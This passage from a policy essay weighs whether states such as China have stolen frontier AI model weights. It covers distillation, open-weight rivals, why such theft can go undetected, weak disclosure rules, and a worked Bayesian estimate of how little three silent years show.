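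General caution is a poor reason to think that China has not tried to steal a model. On December 4, 2026, the New York Times reported that suspected Chinese hackers had broken into sensitive CIA and FBI networks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches amid AI*. A government willing to do that isn't avoiding dangerous targets altogether. Suspected Chinese hackers also posed as an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal AI policy experts' logins, according to Stan's *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (2026). But those logins would be little use for reaching model weights, so this isn't evidence of an attempt to steal a model.

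A state might also be waiting to steal a later model. Banerjee suggests that a thief may get only one chance, because developers would tighten security after a theft, though he would not be surprised if thieves got many chances. A state that expected only one would have reason to save it for a model that greatly speeds up AI research.

Repeated failure by China looks less likely if outside estimates of developers' security are right. The Financial Times reported, also on December 4, that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, a level meant to stop criminals but not capable states. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. A developer at SL3 might well defeat a few cautious attempts, but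 it would be surprising if it defeated a long series of China's best attempts.

Anthropic's disclosures are also slight evidence against failed attempts at theft. The company has publicly accused Chinese AI companies of distillation and a Chinese state group of using Claude for espionage, so it is willing to name Chinese attackers. If it had expelled Chinese hackers from the systems that hold its weights, it might have announced that too. But admitting that intruders had reached those systems would be more embarrassing than admitting that customers had misused a product.

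The scale of distillation is evidence that China's government has not stolen model weights and shared them with Chinese companies. If it had given Alibaba the weights of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Alibaba could have run the models on its own machines, with no accounts for Anthropic to ban. It would hardly have needed the 151 million exchanges, which targeted those two models. But if an intelligence agency had stolen a model and kept it for its own hackers, Chinese companies would still be distilling as they do now.

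For models already on sale, the best explanation is probably that theft is unnecessary. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, drew attention for matching the agentic abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. Anyone, including the Russian government, can download an open-weight model. A state that can legally get a similar model within a year has little reason to risk a major theft for the current one. Distillation also carries little risk. Just Security finds that companies that do it have faced no meaningful legal or commercial consequences.

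That reasoning doesn't apply to unreleased models, which outsiders can't distill because they can't query them. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the theft of these models is the real danger. Outsiders can't tell from public evidence whether states haven't tried to steal them, have tried and failed, or have succeeded in secret.

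The explanations also affect the two lower bounds differently. Only failure by a state that was seriously trying would count against the lower bound on capability. If China and Russia have not tried, or had no need to, they may be just as capable as the argument claims, but the lower bound on how often they steal, based on North Korea's record of thefts, would be too high.

### Why a stolen model can stay secret

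Theft of model weights is harder to notice than theft of cryptocurrency, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place and the model goes on answering customers as before. When cryptocurrency is stolen from an exchange, the exchange soon notices the loss, and anyone can see the transfers on the blockchain.

A developer would have to learn of the theft some other way. Its logs might show that someone read the weights, but a skilled intruder may be able to alter the logs. Its network monitoring might detect the outgoing data, unless the thief sends it slowly or disguises it as ordinary traffic. American intelligence agencies might find the stolen model by spying on the thief, but they would have a reason to keep the discovery secret to protect their source. A developer that finds an intruder may still be unable to tell whether the intruder copied anything.

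Even thefts that a company knows about can take a long time to become public. OpenAI told its staff and board about the messaging breach in April 2023, and the public learned of it from the New York Times in July 2024. Ding was indicted about 22 months after his first uploads.

Few rules would force a developer to announce a theft of weights. Laws on data breaches mostly protect personal information, which a weights file isn't. Three other sets of rules come closer:

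- The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule in 2023 that gives publicly traded companies four business days to disclose a cyberattack once they judge it material, meaning important to investors. The attorney general can delay the announcement on national security grounds. A developer whose shares don't trade publicly has no such duty.
- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. A theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so the law doesn't cover a stolen copy that has not yet hurt anyone.
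- The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) asks the developers that signed it to report serious security breaches, including exfiltration of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. The report goes to the regulator, and the code doesn't require the developer to tell the public.

A theft could therefore reach a regulator without reaching the press. None of these rules helps if the developer never notices the theft.

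### How much three years of silence shows

The absence of public cases is stronger evidence that thefts are rare if most thefts become public. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of a state stealing a frontier model's weights is equally likely to be 30% or 3%. Three years then pass without a public case.

If a quarter of thefts become public, the yearly chance of a public case is 7.5% on the high estimate and 0.75% on the low one. The chance of three years without a public case is then 0.925³, or about 79%, on the high estimate and 0.9925³, or about 98%, on the low one. Since the forecaster began with even odds, the probability that the high estimate is right becomes

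0.79 / (0.79 + 0.98) ≈ 45%

It began at 50%, so three years of silence have barely changed it. The next table repeats the calculation for other rates of disclosure.

| Share of thefts that become public | Chance of three silent years if the yearly risk is 30% | Chance of three silent years if the yearly risk is 3% | Updated probability that the risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 99% | 48% |
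| 25% | 79% | 98% | 45% |
| 50% | 61% | 96% | 39% |
| 100% | 34% | 91% | 27% |

The lack of publicly known thefts is only weak evidence against theft when thefts are rarely disclosed. Even if every theft became public immediately, three years without one would still leave a 27% probability that the higher figure was right.

Delays in disclosure weaken the evidence further. If every theft became public after two years, roughly the delay in Ding's case, three years without a reported theft would rule out thefts only in the first year. The probability of the high estimate would then fall to about 42% instead of 27%.

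The same example also gives the chance that a theft has already happened in secret. The forecaster would start with about a 37% chance of at least one theft in three years. If a quarter of thefts become public immediately, three years without a public case lower that chance only to about 29%. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real share of thefts that become public. A forecaster who thinks that share is low should lower an earlier estimate only slightly when no case surfaces.
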